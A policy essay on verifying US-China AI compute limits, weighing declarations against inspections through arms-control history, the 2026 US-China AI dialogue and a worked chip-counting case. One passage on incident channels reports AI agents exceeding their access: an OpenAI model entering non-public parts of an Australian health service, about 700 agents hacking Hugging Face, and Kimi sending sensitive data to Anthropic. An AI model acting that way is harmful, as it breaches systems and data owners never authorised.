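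The AI equivalent of the foil is a cryptographic *commitment*, a record that prevents the operator from changing data later without letting the inspector read it until the operator reveals it. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, everything that enters or leaves a cluster passes through a device that records commitments to the encrypted traffic. Inspectors then pick outputs at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation would have predicted them well. The better the prediction, the less information from a secret job the output can carry.

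*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from MIRI, proposes a verification system that operators could quickly fit to existing data centres. Inspectors at first receive only *hashes*, short strings that a standard formula computes from the data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash. An isolated system then reruns some of the computations and releases its findings in a format that both sides agreed beforehand.

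A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party prove that a statement is true, such as "this run used less than 10^24 FLOP", without revealing anything else. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the researcher Yonadav Shavit thinks such proofs need too much computation to be practical for large training runs. Shavit would instead run the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

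Daley cites recent work that measured how much unnecessary information leaked in six narrowly defined verification tasks, and found ways to reduce it. This is useful because negotiators can set a limit on leakage only if it can be measured. But the work tested separate tasks, not a whole monitoring system facing a hostile government, which could ask thousands of related questions and combine the answers with its own intelligence. Even yes-or-no answers can leak information if inspectors ask often enough. Inspectors who ask every day whether a large run is under way will learn its start and end dates. A single answer each quarter would hide those dates, but it would also delay the discovery of cheating.

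Harack (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. That may be true for particular claims about particular clusters. Daley considers it a conjecture that a complete system could withstand a state, and notes that no safeguard inside the system can limit what spies learn elsewhere.

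States could instead give full access to a third party that reports only whether each side is complying. This would remove the trade-off in theory, but both states would have to trust the third party to report violations honestly and keep spies out. The CIA's use of UNSCOM to spy on Iraq will make governments doubt that a third party can keep spies out.

A government that wants to correct a rival's exaggerated fears, as well as show that it is complying, has to release some of the information that a filter that reveals only compliance would remove.

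### Whether declarations avoid the problem

Declarations usually reveal less than visits, since the state chooses what to include and no inspectors enter its buildings. But the trade-off still applies. Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of monitoring because the recipient can infer things the state did not intend to reveal.

An attacker could use a list of declared sites to choose targets. Some scholars argue that Iraq resisted requests for lists of its former weapons facilities partly because of this danger. Declaring the largest commercial AI data centres would add little risk, because a rival can already find them from satellite images and planning records. The address of a small military cluster would be much more useful to someone planning an attack or sabotage.

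Hashes could reduce this risk. Suppose a state lists 40 sites and gives inspectors a hash of each entry. The inspectors choose number 17, the state reveals that entry, and the inspectors check that it matches the hash before they visit. The other 39 entries stay secret. If a satellite finds a data centre that isn't on the list, the state can't produce an entry for it that matches one of the hashes. The state would need to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, since a rival could otherwise hash every plausible address and chip count until one matched.

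A state that is behind has a different reason to stay silent, which is to hide its weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. A minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and officials feared that inspections would show the French how little help Britain could give. If a government has fewer AI chips than its rival assumes, saying so might calm the rival, but it could also reduce the government's bargaining power and worry its allies.

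The leader has the opposite problem, because a truthful declaration shows how large its lead is and may show competitors which methods work, which is why Anthropic removed so much from METR's report. Daley adds that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has little reason to give its rival even advance warning of a training run. Rounding the figures or delaying them by six months would protect some secrets, but a rounded total would still reveal a threefold lead in chips.

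## Judging what governments will accept

Even an inspection system that caught every cheat and leaked no secrets would need two governments to accept it. Governments have often argued about inspection when they disagreed about the limit itself. Anyone judging a proposal has to work out which objections a better inspection design could resolve.

### Inspection before disarmament

In June 1946 the American diplomat Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The United States would hand over control in stages, once the authority could check everyone else. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and then deciding how to check. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from a 1980s study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the Americans as believing that promises to disarm were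 empty without adequate control, while the Soviets saw checks without disarmament as espionage.

In 1961 V. Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, said Moscow favoured strict control over disarmament but opposed "control over armaments". Under that policy, inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy 100 missiles but could not count the ones it kept. Exchanging AI chip counts before any limit exists would be control over armaments in Zorin's sense.

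The Soviet fear had some basis. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the two countries allow flights over each other's territory, the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about where those forces were, which aerial photographs would have supplied. SIPRI concludes that such openness could reduce fear between states with good intentions, but could endanger the weaker side if the hostility continued.

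Some American demands for inspection were not serious either. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would enjoy having Soviet colonels walk through its secret workshops. Moscow did discuss inspections. A count cited by SIPRI found intrusive checks in six of the nine formal Soviet proposals, compared with 20 of the 22 American ones.

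The best-known haggling was over a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so inspectors would need to visit some of the sites. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year, down from 20, and the Soviet Union was offering three, after refusing any for a time. If there were 50 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union and one was a secret test, seven visits chosen at random would have a 14 per cent chance of finding it, and three would have a 6 per cent chance. Good seismic data would have improved both figures, but the difference between them hardly seems large enough to decide whether a ban was safe.

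The two sides never agreed on a number. That August they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's tests from outside. They continued testing underground. An AI agreement could similarly limit only the large data centres that satellites can see.

Nancy Gallagher argues in a 1999 book, also called *The Politics of Verification*, that what counts as "adequate" verification is a political judgement. SIPRI agrees that the idea is subjective and that groups with different interests will interpret it differently. In the earlier example of AI data halls, inspectors who visited 20 of 200 had a 35 per cent chance of finding a violation. A government that wants a deal might call that a useful deterrent, while one that doesn't will point to the 65 per cent chance of missing it. Before the design work begins, negotiators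 can test an objection by asking the objector what chance of detection would be enough. If no figure would be enough, the objector probably opposes the limit itself.

### When rivals let inspectors in

Soviet policy eventually changed fast. In the mid-1980s a Soviet military journal still dismissed Western proposals for openness about troop movements as "legitimized espionage". By the end of 1987 the Soviet Union had accepted inspections of its manoeuvres and missile sites.

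Vaynman, one of the two scholars who described the transparency-security trade-off, attributes such moments to political change at home in the 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*. The book catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only a little more common than wars between states. Vaynman argues that whether an agreement has inspectors or relies on self-reporting depends on what each side believed about the other beforehand and what made it less sure of that belief.

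A state that is confident its rival will behave has little need for a formal agreement, but it may *hedge* by signing a lightly monitored one if an election or a change of leader makes it less confident. A state that is confident its rival will cheat signs nothing, but if upheaval in the rival's politics makes cheating seem less certain, it may take a *risk* on cooperation, though only with intrusive monitoring.

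An invented example shows why. A state gains 4 from restraint if its rival is honest and loses 6 if the rival cheats. Self-reporting lowers the state's payoff by 0.3 and reduces the loss from cheating to 4. Intrusive inspection lowers the payoff by 1, mostly because it exposes secrets, and reduces the loss from cheating to 1. Having no agreement is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Informal restraint | Self-reporting | Intrusive inspection | Best choice |
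|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 | Informal restraint |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | Self-reporting |
| 50% | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0.5 | Intrusive inspection |
| 90% | −5.0 | −3.5 | −1.5 | No agreement |

Vaynman's opening case is the INF Treaty. In December 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were studying President Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the midterm elections. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. The treaty followed that December, and Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made it possible.

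The Republicans lost heavily in the midterms of November 2026, which gives Chinese officials similar material to study. When President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, he told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and if Vaynman is right, doubt about who will succeed him is a reason to put agreements in writing.

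The theory may be harder to apply to AI, because a government may think that being cheated would be a catastrophe. If every loss from cheating in the example were ten times as large, a state would refuse any agreement unless it thought the chance of cheating was below about 21 per cent. Even then it would insist on intrusive inspection unless almost certain its rival was honest. A government that believes AI will decide who dominates the world therefore needs more trust and more inspection than Reagan did.

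### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side, said that month that he did not think there would be any such talks if China were ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he plans to put American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

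The talks began in New York in September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

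Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists two results on AI: a dialogue, whose next round is in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

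Progress after that was slow. On November 10 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) described the talks as "still a work in progress". A week later the governments had still not given a date for the November round.

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). New American restrictions on AI chips had just increased tensions between the two countries.

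It is unclear whether the November round took place. The technical talks Rubio mentioned might count as that round, but neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting or a result. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs out on January 10, 2027.

### What the two governments will share

| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
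|---|---|
| Warnings of serious AI incidents | Both agreed to a channel in September; they were still developing it in November |
| Views on risks and benefits | Both agreed to exchange them |
| Ways of testing models before release | Bessent expects an exchange; China's public summary did not list it |
| Chip counts, training runs and unreleased models | No announced exchange |
| Inspections | No announced plan |
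| A slower pace of development | No commitment from either side |

The incident channel is for notifying the other side of accidents, not training runs. It could correct a mistaken belief that an accident was an attack. It won't show either side how many chips the other has or how fast the other is moving, and there is no limit for it to verify.

Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel or what a government should do after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Three cases from 2026 show how hard it is to decide what counts as an incident. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. In July about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to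 Anthropic. Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing about the Australian case, and Beijing would have been embarrassed to report the Kimi case.

The channel also works only if officials answer it. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said that named contacts, agreed types of incident and emergency procedures would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. His main argument for the channel is that it requires only shared vulnerability, not strategic trust. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that the channel would be easy to set up but expected it to do little to reduce competition, and noted that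 the companies were not part of it.

An exchange of testing methods may matter more, because declared test scores are hard to compare without one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, suggested starting with tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape human control. Technical safety research is more established in the United States than in China, so China would probably learn more from the exchange at first. The United States might still benefit, because a dangerous Chinese model that anyone can download would also threaten Americans.

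### What Washington wants

Bessent gave the clearest American argument for openness after the New York meeting, when he said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). But in June he had said the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

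These statements are compatible if the transparency is about accidents and rogue users. In October Bessent told Brown (2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*) that the administration wanted "safe acceleration". He said that government reviews of new models are voluntary, though the administration reserves the right to intervene. When asked about executives who warn that they could lose control of their models, he said those executives should slow down.

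Trump has said he doesn't mind guardrails as long as they don't leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The article also notes that Bessent's November speech on the dialogue contained no commitment to slow down.

At home, the administration relies on the voluntary White House Accord of September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These auditors could one day confirm the figures in an American declaration. Their work is domestic for now, and a Chinese official would have to trust auditors that American companies chose and paid.

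### What Beijing wants

Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry says it wants dialogue with the United States to rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. In September, the ministry dismissed calls to slow down frontier models, arguing that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance. According to Lim and Kok, Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up.

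A freeze would apply the same rule to both sides but preserve any lead one already had. If the United States had three million advanced chips and China had one million, the United States would keep its threefold lead. Disclosure would also be riskier for China than for the United States. American officials could use a complete list of Chinese chips to find out which ones had got past the export controls, and then close the gap that let them through. The September proposal did not cover the controls, so Washington has so far offered nothing in exchange for that risk. China has long treated nuclear weapons in a similar way. It has promised since 1964 never to use them first, but it doesn't publish how many it has.

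Some Chinese scholars are more open to checks than their government. Dong (2026), another Tsinghua researcher, complains in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that American institutions write most of the safety standards for models that American companies build, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" also serve as industrial policy. But Dong accepts that a Chinese safety pledge does little to reassure Washington without outside verification.

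Dong proposes checks that the two countries could set up without waiting to trust each other. Third parties would run tests that others can repeat, systems would keep tamper-evident records of what a model did, and cryptographic proofs would establish facts about a model without revealing its contents. Both countries would help design the checks on the assumption that someone is trying to evade them, and the checks would continue after a model's release. This is much closer to Baruch's order than to Gromyko's. It is one scholar's view, though, and it concerns the safety of models more than the number of chips or the pace of research.

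On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published the joint US-Chinese paper by Shih and colleagues. It examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Audits like METR's, zero-knowledge proofs and monitoring equipment in data centres seem to fit these labels, respectively. The paper makes only cautious claims about how ready the methods are and commits neither government to anything, but it gives officials on both sides a shared vocabulary that neither government imposed on the other.

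Britain has proposed a wider arrangement, a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek it, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, but Trump's opposition to global rules makes a binding compact unlikely. Incident disclosure looks like the easiest part to agree on, since the two countries have already accepted it between themselves.

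### Companies that ask for brakes

Some of the strongest calls for verification in 2026 came from American developers. In June Anthropic published a report on AI that improves itself. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, writes that Anthropic said a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who kept going while others paused could take the lead.

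According to Amodo, the AI company staff who signed the July statement on pacing also asked the US government to support work on the missing tools. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, then urged Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement and to use their September meeting to win more time for work on controlling AI. The agreed results of the meeting did not include a slower pace. OpenAI's leaders made their proposal for limits based on perplexity in November.

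Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in a widely discussed essay on September 12, but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger for the US and the world". That warning may make a slowdown easier to defend in Washington, but it gives officials in Beijing a reason to suspect that the purpose is to keep China behind, especially since Anthropic is one of the leading AI companies. Amodei could be sincere about both the slowdown and the danger. Goldstein is equally suspicious of China, and thinks its interest in safeguards is largely a way to reduce the American advantage.

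The American public seems ready for a slower pace. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent said AI was developing too slowly. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia more excited about AI and North Americans more nervous. These results suggest that an American president could defend a limit to voters, but they are much weaker evidence on whether voters would accept Chinese inspectors in a Texas data centre.

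### The case against arms control

*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that a century of agreements has mostly harmed the United States. In Dodge's account, the United States follows treaties to the letter and often restrains itself further out of respect for their "spirit", while its adversaries use them to block the American programmes they fear most and ignore the treaties when they become inconvenient. Dodge adds that American officials are slow to denounce violations because they want the arms control process to continue.

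Dodge's historical examples are uncomfortable for supporters of an AI agreement. The United States stopped testing nuclear warheads in the 1990s and greatly slowed the modernisation of its nuclear forces, but its adversaries did not do the same. China got richer and built up its arsenal. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits Dodge's argument exactly.

But that programme broke a treaty that had no inspections. Under New START, American officials became unsure whether Russia was complying with the warhead limit only after inspections had stopped. So the record supports Dodge best on agreements that rely on good faith, and much less on those with strong verification. Russia's suspension of New START shows, though, how easily a party can end the checks.

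Dodge also argues that adversaries arm to achieve their own political goals, with little regard for what the United States does. This weakens the case for reassurance more than the case for inspection. If it is true of China, an honest American declaration would do little to slow Chinese AI. The evidence is mixed. Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project, but the Minuteman programme kept growing after the missile gap had disappeared. Before offering a declaration, a government should check whether its rival's spending has ever responded to news that a threat was smaller than feared.

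In a foreword to the study, Keith Payne recalls the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control must fail between hostile states and becomes possible only once relations improve. Both Gray's view and Vaynman's argument can explain 1987, when relations were improving and Washington had moved from near certainty that Moscow would cheat to real doubt. With China today, Gray would wait for better relations, while Vaynman's theory suggests that uncertainty about cheating is enough if the inspections are strong. Payne and Dodge recommend a "red team", a group of officials who look for wishful thinking in the American position. Supporters of an agreement should want one too, since it would make the result easier to defend.

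### Who gains from lists and who from inspectors

| | Declarations | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | Can shape the format and the tests, but shows how large its lead is | Could learn whether its rival is secretly catching up, but exposes its best methods |
| State behind | Can show that it is less of a threat, but reveals weaknesses and smuggled chips | Could confirm that the leader has really slowed down, but opens its supply chain to foreign officials |
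| Companies | Cheap if the figures cover the whole industry, costly if they reveal one firm's plans | Could stop competitors from cheating on a pause, but risk leaks and delays |

The leading state needs less reassurance from its rival's declaration, so it may refuse to concede much to get one. Bessent's remark that there would be no talks if China were ahead suggests that the United States negotiates because it expects to set the terms. If China catches up, the United States will have more to learn from Chinese disclosures but less power to decide their form.

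Companies could probably safely disclose more than they do. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that developers in both countries already understand most industry-level facts about how computation, data and model design relate to capability. Publishing these facts would therefore be unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. This is a reasonable case for sharing figures on general trends, but it doesn't extend to the size and date of a company's next training run, which competitors don't know and are keen to learn.

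Inspections face harder obstacles in both countries. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. An administration that would not let foreigners use those models is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors examine unreleased ones. Goldstein also cites reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, which would make its offices even more sensitive. Brown reports a warning from China's spy chief that others could use AI for "cognitive" warfare against the government. Officials who share that fear will be reluctant to let Americans examine their data centres.

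Declarations are also easier than inspections under American law. A president can exchange data with China under a political agreement, as with the incident channel, but a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, although the United States has continued to observe the treaty's ban on tests. An American president could therefore offer declarations long before a treaty with inspections was ready, but the next president could stop them just as easily.

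## Combining the two in one agreement: a worked case

Suppose State A and State B are negotiating a limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on any single training run. A's analysts fear that B has as many as 4 million advanced AI chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. B declares 1.2 million. A wants to know whether its fear was exaggerated, and whether B could break the limit without A noticing.

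### What the declaration settles

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, B's 1.2 million chips need about 1.7 gigawatts (GW). A estimates from satellites and other sensors that the AI data centres it has found in B use between 1.6 and 2.0 GW, enough for 1.14 to 1.43 million chips.

| | Chips | Power | FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's worst fear | 4,000,000 | 5.6 GW | 1.2 × 10^28 |
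| Top of A's estimate | 1,430,000 | 2.0 GW | 4.4 × 10^27 |
| B's declaration | 1,200,000 | 1.7 GW | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| Most chips left unexplained | 230,000 | 0.32 GW | 7 × 10^26 |
| Enough to reach the limit | 161,000 | 0.23 GW | 5 × 10^26 |

If B had 4 million chips, as A fears in the worst case, it would have to be hiding almost 2.6 million of them at sites A has never found. Even at 100,000 chips per site, B would need 26 secret sites using 3.6 GW in total. A can safely abandon the 4 million figure.

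But A can't rule out 230,000 undeclared chips, and in 90 days they could perform

230,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP

which is above the limit. A has no evidence that B is cheating, since B's declaration falls within A's range. The trouble is that A's estimate could be wrong by about 0.2 GW in either direction. That hardly matters for deciding between 1.2 million chips and 4 million, which differ by 3.9 GW. It matters a great deal for detecting an extra 161,000 chips, which need only 0.23 GW. Data good enough to reassure can be too coarse to show compliance.

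Older arms control could tolerate larger gaps. SIPRI's *Verification of the CFE Treaty* reports that Western experts considering how to check limits on tanks and other weapons in Europe were coming to regard a deviation of 20 to 30 per cent as militarily significant. B's unexplained chips come to 19 per cent of its declaration, yet they are enough for a forbidden training run.

Better satellites would not solve the problem. If B were willing to train for a year, it would need only about 40,000 hidden chips, which would add 3 per cent to its declared power use. B might not even need hidden chips, because the 1.2 million it declared could reach the limit in 12 days. A's negotiators should worry at least as much about how B uses its declared chips as about whether it has hidden others.

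### What to add, and in what order

A and B could put declarations and inspections in one agreement and bring them in by stages.

| Stage | What both states do | What A can learn about B |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Exchange lists of sites, chips and power; open a standing body for questions; promise to respect the limit | Whether the estimate of 4 million was wrong |
| Days 1–90 | Answer questions, hand over purchase records and correct mistakes without penalty | Whether B bought many more chips than it declared |
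| Days 91–210 | Let inspectors count chips and measure power in halls the other side picks | Whether the list is accurate, and how to improve A's own estimates |
| From day 211 | Accept monitoring of what declared chips are doing, and challenge inspections elsewhere | Whether B is keeping to the limit |

The lists come first because inspectors need to know where to go. Purchase records come before the visits because they are quick to check and may show how many chips are missing. Inspectors count the chips before anyone installs monitors so they know which chips the monitors have to cover.

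For the first 210 days, neither side can properly check the other's promise to respect the limit. The states could reduce this serious weakness by monitoring their largest halls as soon as the equipment is ready. The promise is still worth having at the start, because without it A and B might each be tempted to hurry when the lists show that they are almost level.

### When the figures disagree

Suppose A asks why B's sites seem to use more power than the declared chips should need. B replies that its cooling is inefficient and the true figure is 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Then 1.2 million chips need 1.8 GW, the middle of A's range, and the maximum number of unexplained chips falls to about 133,000. A can test this answer by counting chips and measuring power in a few halls it chooses. If B is right, A can also improve its estimates for similar sites.

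The answer only narrows the gap, because 133,000 chips could still reach the limit in 109 days. To narrow it further, A will need the purchase records and perhaps a challenge inspection.

A should give the site, the date and the size of the discrepancy in its question, without alleging a violation or revealing how it knows. While it waits, A can plan for 1.43 million chips, but it has no reason to go back to 4 million. B should reply with documents within, say, 14 days, and offer a visit if they don't settle the matter. If B misses the deadline or refuses the visit, A can demand a challenge inspection. A should not make a formal accusation until B has blocked that inspection or inspectors have found a violation.

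Fourteen days is too long if a monitor detects a huge training run in progress, because B's declared chips could finish one in 12 days. Such alarms need a faster procedure. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986) is a useful model. It required a state that received an inspection request to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. A dispute over whether the request was justified could not delay the visit. On that schedule, inspectors responding to an alarm at the start of a 12-day run would enter B by the time the run was about one-eighth complete.

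### Bodies that ask before they accuse

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a permanent forum for such questions in December 1972. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* describes it as a joint body for promoting the SALT agreements. Later treaties had similar commissions, and much of their work was mundane. In 1995 the Americans complained to START's commission that Russia was carrying inspectors in cargo aircraft not equipped for passengers. Russia assured them that it was ending the practice, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) records that Washington considered the matter resolved. Without a forum, a small complaint like this could have become a reason to stop inspections.

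A forum can't make a state give a satisfactory answer, though. The SALT commission failed to resolve American complaints about a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk.

The closest parallel to A's problem comes from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed on November 19, 1990. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The day before the signing, delegates exchanged books of data in Vienna. According to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, US officials told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low.

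Soviet diplomats replied that their army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989. It had sent another 8,000 to Asia or to depots beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. The Soviet foreign minister had given Washington detailed figures in October.

The treaty gave governments 90 days to correct their data and a Joint Consultative Group where they could question one another. The group met almost continuously that winter. By January 1991, American intelligence put the discrepancy at only 2,000 to 3,000 items, and it was no longer an obstacle to ratification. Gertz gave a higher figure in *Moscow's CFE data proves to be false*. He reported that the gap had fallen from 40,000 to 17,000 as American agencies revised their own estimates, and that a senior CIA official still thought the Soviet data appeared false.

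Another dispute was harder to resolve. The Soviet military had transferred some equipment to naval infantry, coastal defence and other forces, and argued that the treaty didn't cover those forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* puts the uncounted equipment at more than 6,000 items. Better intelligence could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the treaty covered. James Woolsey, the American negotiator, told the Soviet defence minister that the United States would accept his position "over my dead body", and Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate.

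A Soviet general brought a compromise to Washington in May 1991. The next month the Soviet Union agreed to count the naval and coastal equipment against its limits and to make equivalent cuts elsewhere. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate in July. The parties could raise the problem in the consultative group, but solving it took direct talks between Washington and Moscow. A and B's standing body will therefore need a quick way to refer disputes to their leaders.

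Careful drafting can prevent some of these disputes. If B moved 200,000 chips to its navy, or rented that many from a company in a third country, it might claim that the chips didn't count. The agreement should cover every chip that B owns or controls, whoever operates it and wherever it is.

One American paper urging conditions on Senate approval, also hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, treated the Soviet data as false and proposed calculating the required Soviet cuts from American intelligence instead. The suspicion was partly right, because the Soviet Union had left out thousands of items the treaty covered. But if Washington had insisted on its first estimate, it would have demanded the destruction of a great many weapons that were no longer in the treaty area.

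### From notices to inspections in Europe

The CFE Treaty came at the end of a 15-year sequence in which European states accepted notification first and inspection later.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | CFE Treaty, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops | 42 days' notice of exercises with 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Detailed lists of weapons, units and locations |
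| Access | Observers only if the host invited them | Compulsory invitations at 17,000 troops; up to three inspections a year in each country | A yearly quota of inspections at declared units and sites |
| Suspected undeclared activity | No right to inspect | Covered by the same three inspections | Challenge inspections, which the host could refuse |
| Limits | None | No exercise above 40,000 troops without about a year's notice, or above 75,000 without about two | Almost 79,000 weapons for each alliance |

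The Stockholm agreement already combined reassurance with checks on compliance. Observers came to confirm that an exercise was not threatening, while inspectors came when another state doubted that the host was following the rules. Every state also had a right to "timely clarification" from the others.

The CFE Treaty based its inspection quotas on each state's "objects of verification", mostly military units and storage sites. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*, a state had to accept inspections of 20 per cent of these objects in the first 120 days, then 10 per cent a year during three years of cuts. The quota rose to 20 per cent for the next 120 days, then settled at 15 per cent a year. Challenge inspections could make up 15 per cent of the total at first and 23 per cent in the final phase.

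The Soviet Union declared 910 such objects in February 1991. That would have meant about 182 inspections in the first 120 days, 91 a year during the cuts and 137 a year in the long run. The withdrawals and transfers had reduced the number from about 1,500, a total that would have meant 300 inspections in the first 120 days. A state could therefore receive fewer inspections by declaring fewer sites. A and B could remove this incentive by agreeing on a fixed number of inspections before they exchange lists.

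### Whether the steps created the trust

The timing suggests that the steps did not each build enough trust for the next. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel writing for the OSCE (the security organisation that grew out of the Helsinki talks), says that states applied the Helsinki measures only selectively for more than a decade. They gave notice of 72 large exercises between 1975 and 1986, and observers attended 47 of them under tight restrictions. In 1981 the Soviet Union used large exercises near Poland to intimidate Polish reformers.

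NATO proposed on-site inspections in January 1984, a week after the Stockholm conference opened. The Soviet Union did not indicate that it would accept them until late summer 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to change Soviet policy. The treaty cutting conventional forces followed within about four years. If notices had been building trust steadily since 1975, one would expect more progress before Gorbachev.

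In *East–West Confidence-Building*, Darilek concludes that the cuts resulted far more from the political revolutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and that the Helsinki and Stockholm agreements had little to do with those revolutions. Richter also thinks better relations had to come first.

The early measures may still have helped. Darilek notes that talks on them continued through the crises of the early 1980s, while other arms control stalled, and finds it hard to imagine the cuts coming first. When Soviet policy changed, diplomats had an existing agreement to strengthen and some practice in questioning one another. The timing of inspections probably depended on politics, but the earlier work probably let governments agree on them quickly once they became possible. A and B therefore have a reason to draft inspection rules early, without expecting declarations alone to make either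 side willing to accept them.

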